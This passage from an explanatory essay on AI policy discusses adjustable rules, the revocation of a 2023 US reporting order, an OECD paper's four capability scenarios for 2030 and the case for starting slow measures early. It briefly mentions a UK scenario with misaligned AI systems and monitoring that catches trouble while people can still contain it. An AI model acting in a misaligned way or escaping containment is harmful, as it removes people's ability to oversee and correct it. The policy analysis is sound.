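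But a rule that is easy to change is also easy to abolish. In October 2023 the US government ordered AI developers to report on their most powerful models, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked the order. Anthropic similarly weakened its policy. One remedy is to set a firm process for changing the rules while leaving their details open. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) suggests that public bodies review their AI rules every three or six months and set conditions in advance that automatically trigger tighter controls. The paper does not test this proposal. A legislature could also require officials to publish their evidence before loosening a rule, which would make it harder to drop a rule merely because it had become inconvenient.

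Early, adjustable rules require less from testing than conditional commitments do. They assume that monitoring will give some sign of trouble, though not necessarily proof, while people can still contain it.

### Planning for four futures

Governments also have to choose policies without knowing how fast AI will improve. In a paper for the OECD, *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four possibilities and advise governments to consider all of them.

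| Scenario | What AI can do in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Tasks that take people hours, with frequent errors and a lot of human help |
| Progress slows | Well-defined tasks that take people hours or days, with people reviewing important decisions |
| Progress continues | Many professional computer tasks that take people a month, with people setting the general direction |
| Progress accelerates | Most or all cognitive tasks at least as well as people, working towards broad goals on its own |

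Hobbs and colleagues give no probabilities. The nine experts they interviewed mostly described something between the second and third scenarios, but had little confidence in their predictions and thought a wide range of outcomes plausible. The paper uses information up to October 2025, and part of it is already out of date. In software, AI agents have roughly reached the level that the "slows" scenario gives for 2030. Progress could still stall, but at a higher level than the first scenario describes. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* concludes that AI's capabilities will continue to increase, and its most extreme scenario combines rapid progress with misaligned systems and companies that neglect safety as they race one another.

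If progress stalls, most of the responses will work. Researchers will have time to understand the models, governments will have time to pass laws, and a pause on stronger models will sacrifice little because companies would not be building much better ones anyway. If progress accelerates, a threshold chosen for the old pace will leave too little time to respond, and incident reports may describe models that companies have already replaced. A hospital that starts replacing its old software after the first serious attack may not finish before the next one.

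Governments therefore have reason to begin with the measures that take longest, even when they are unsure those measures will be needed. A reporting law may take two years to pass, and training inspectors who can understand an AI company's records may take as long. If a company has not published a model's weights, it can restrict access to the model in a day, so that decision can wait for more evidence.
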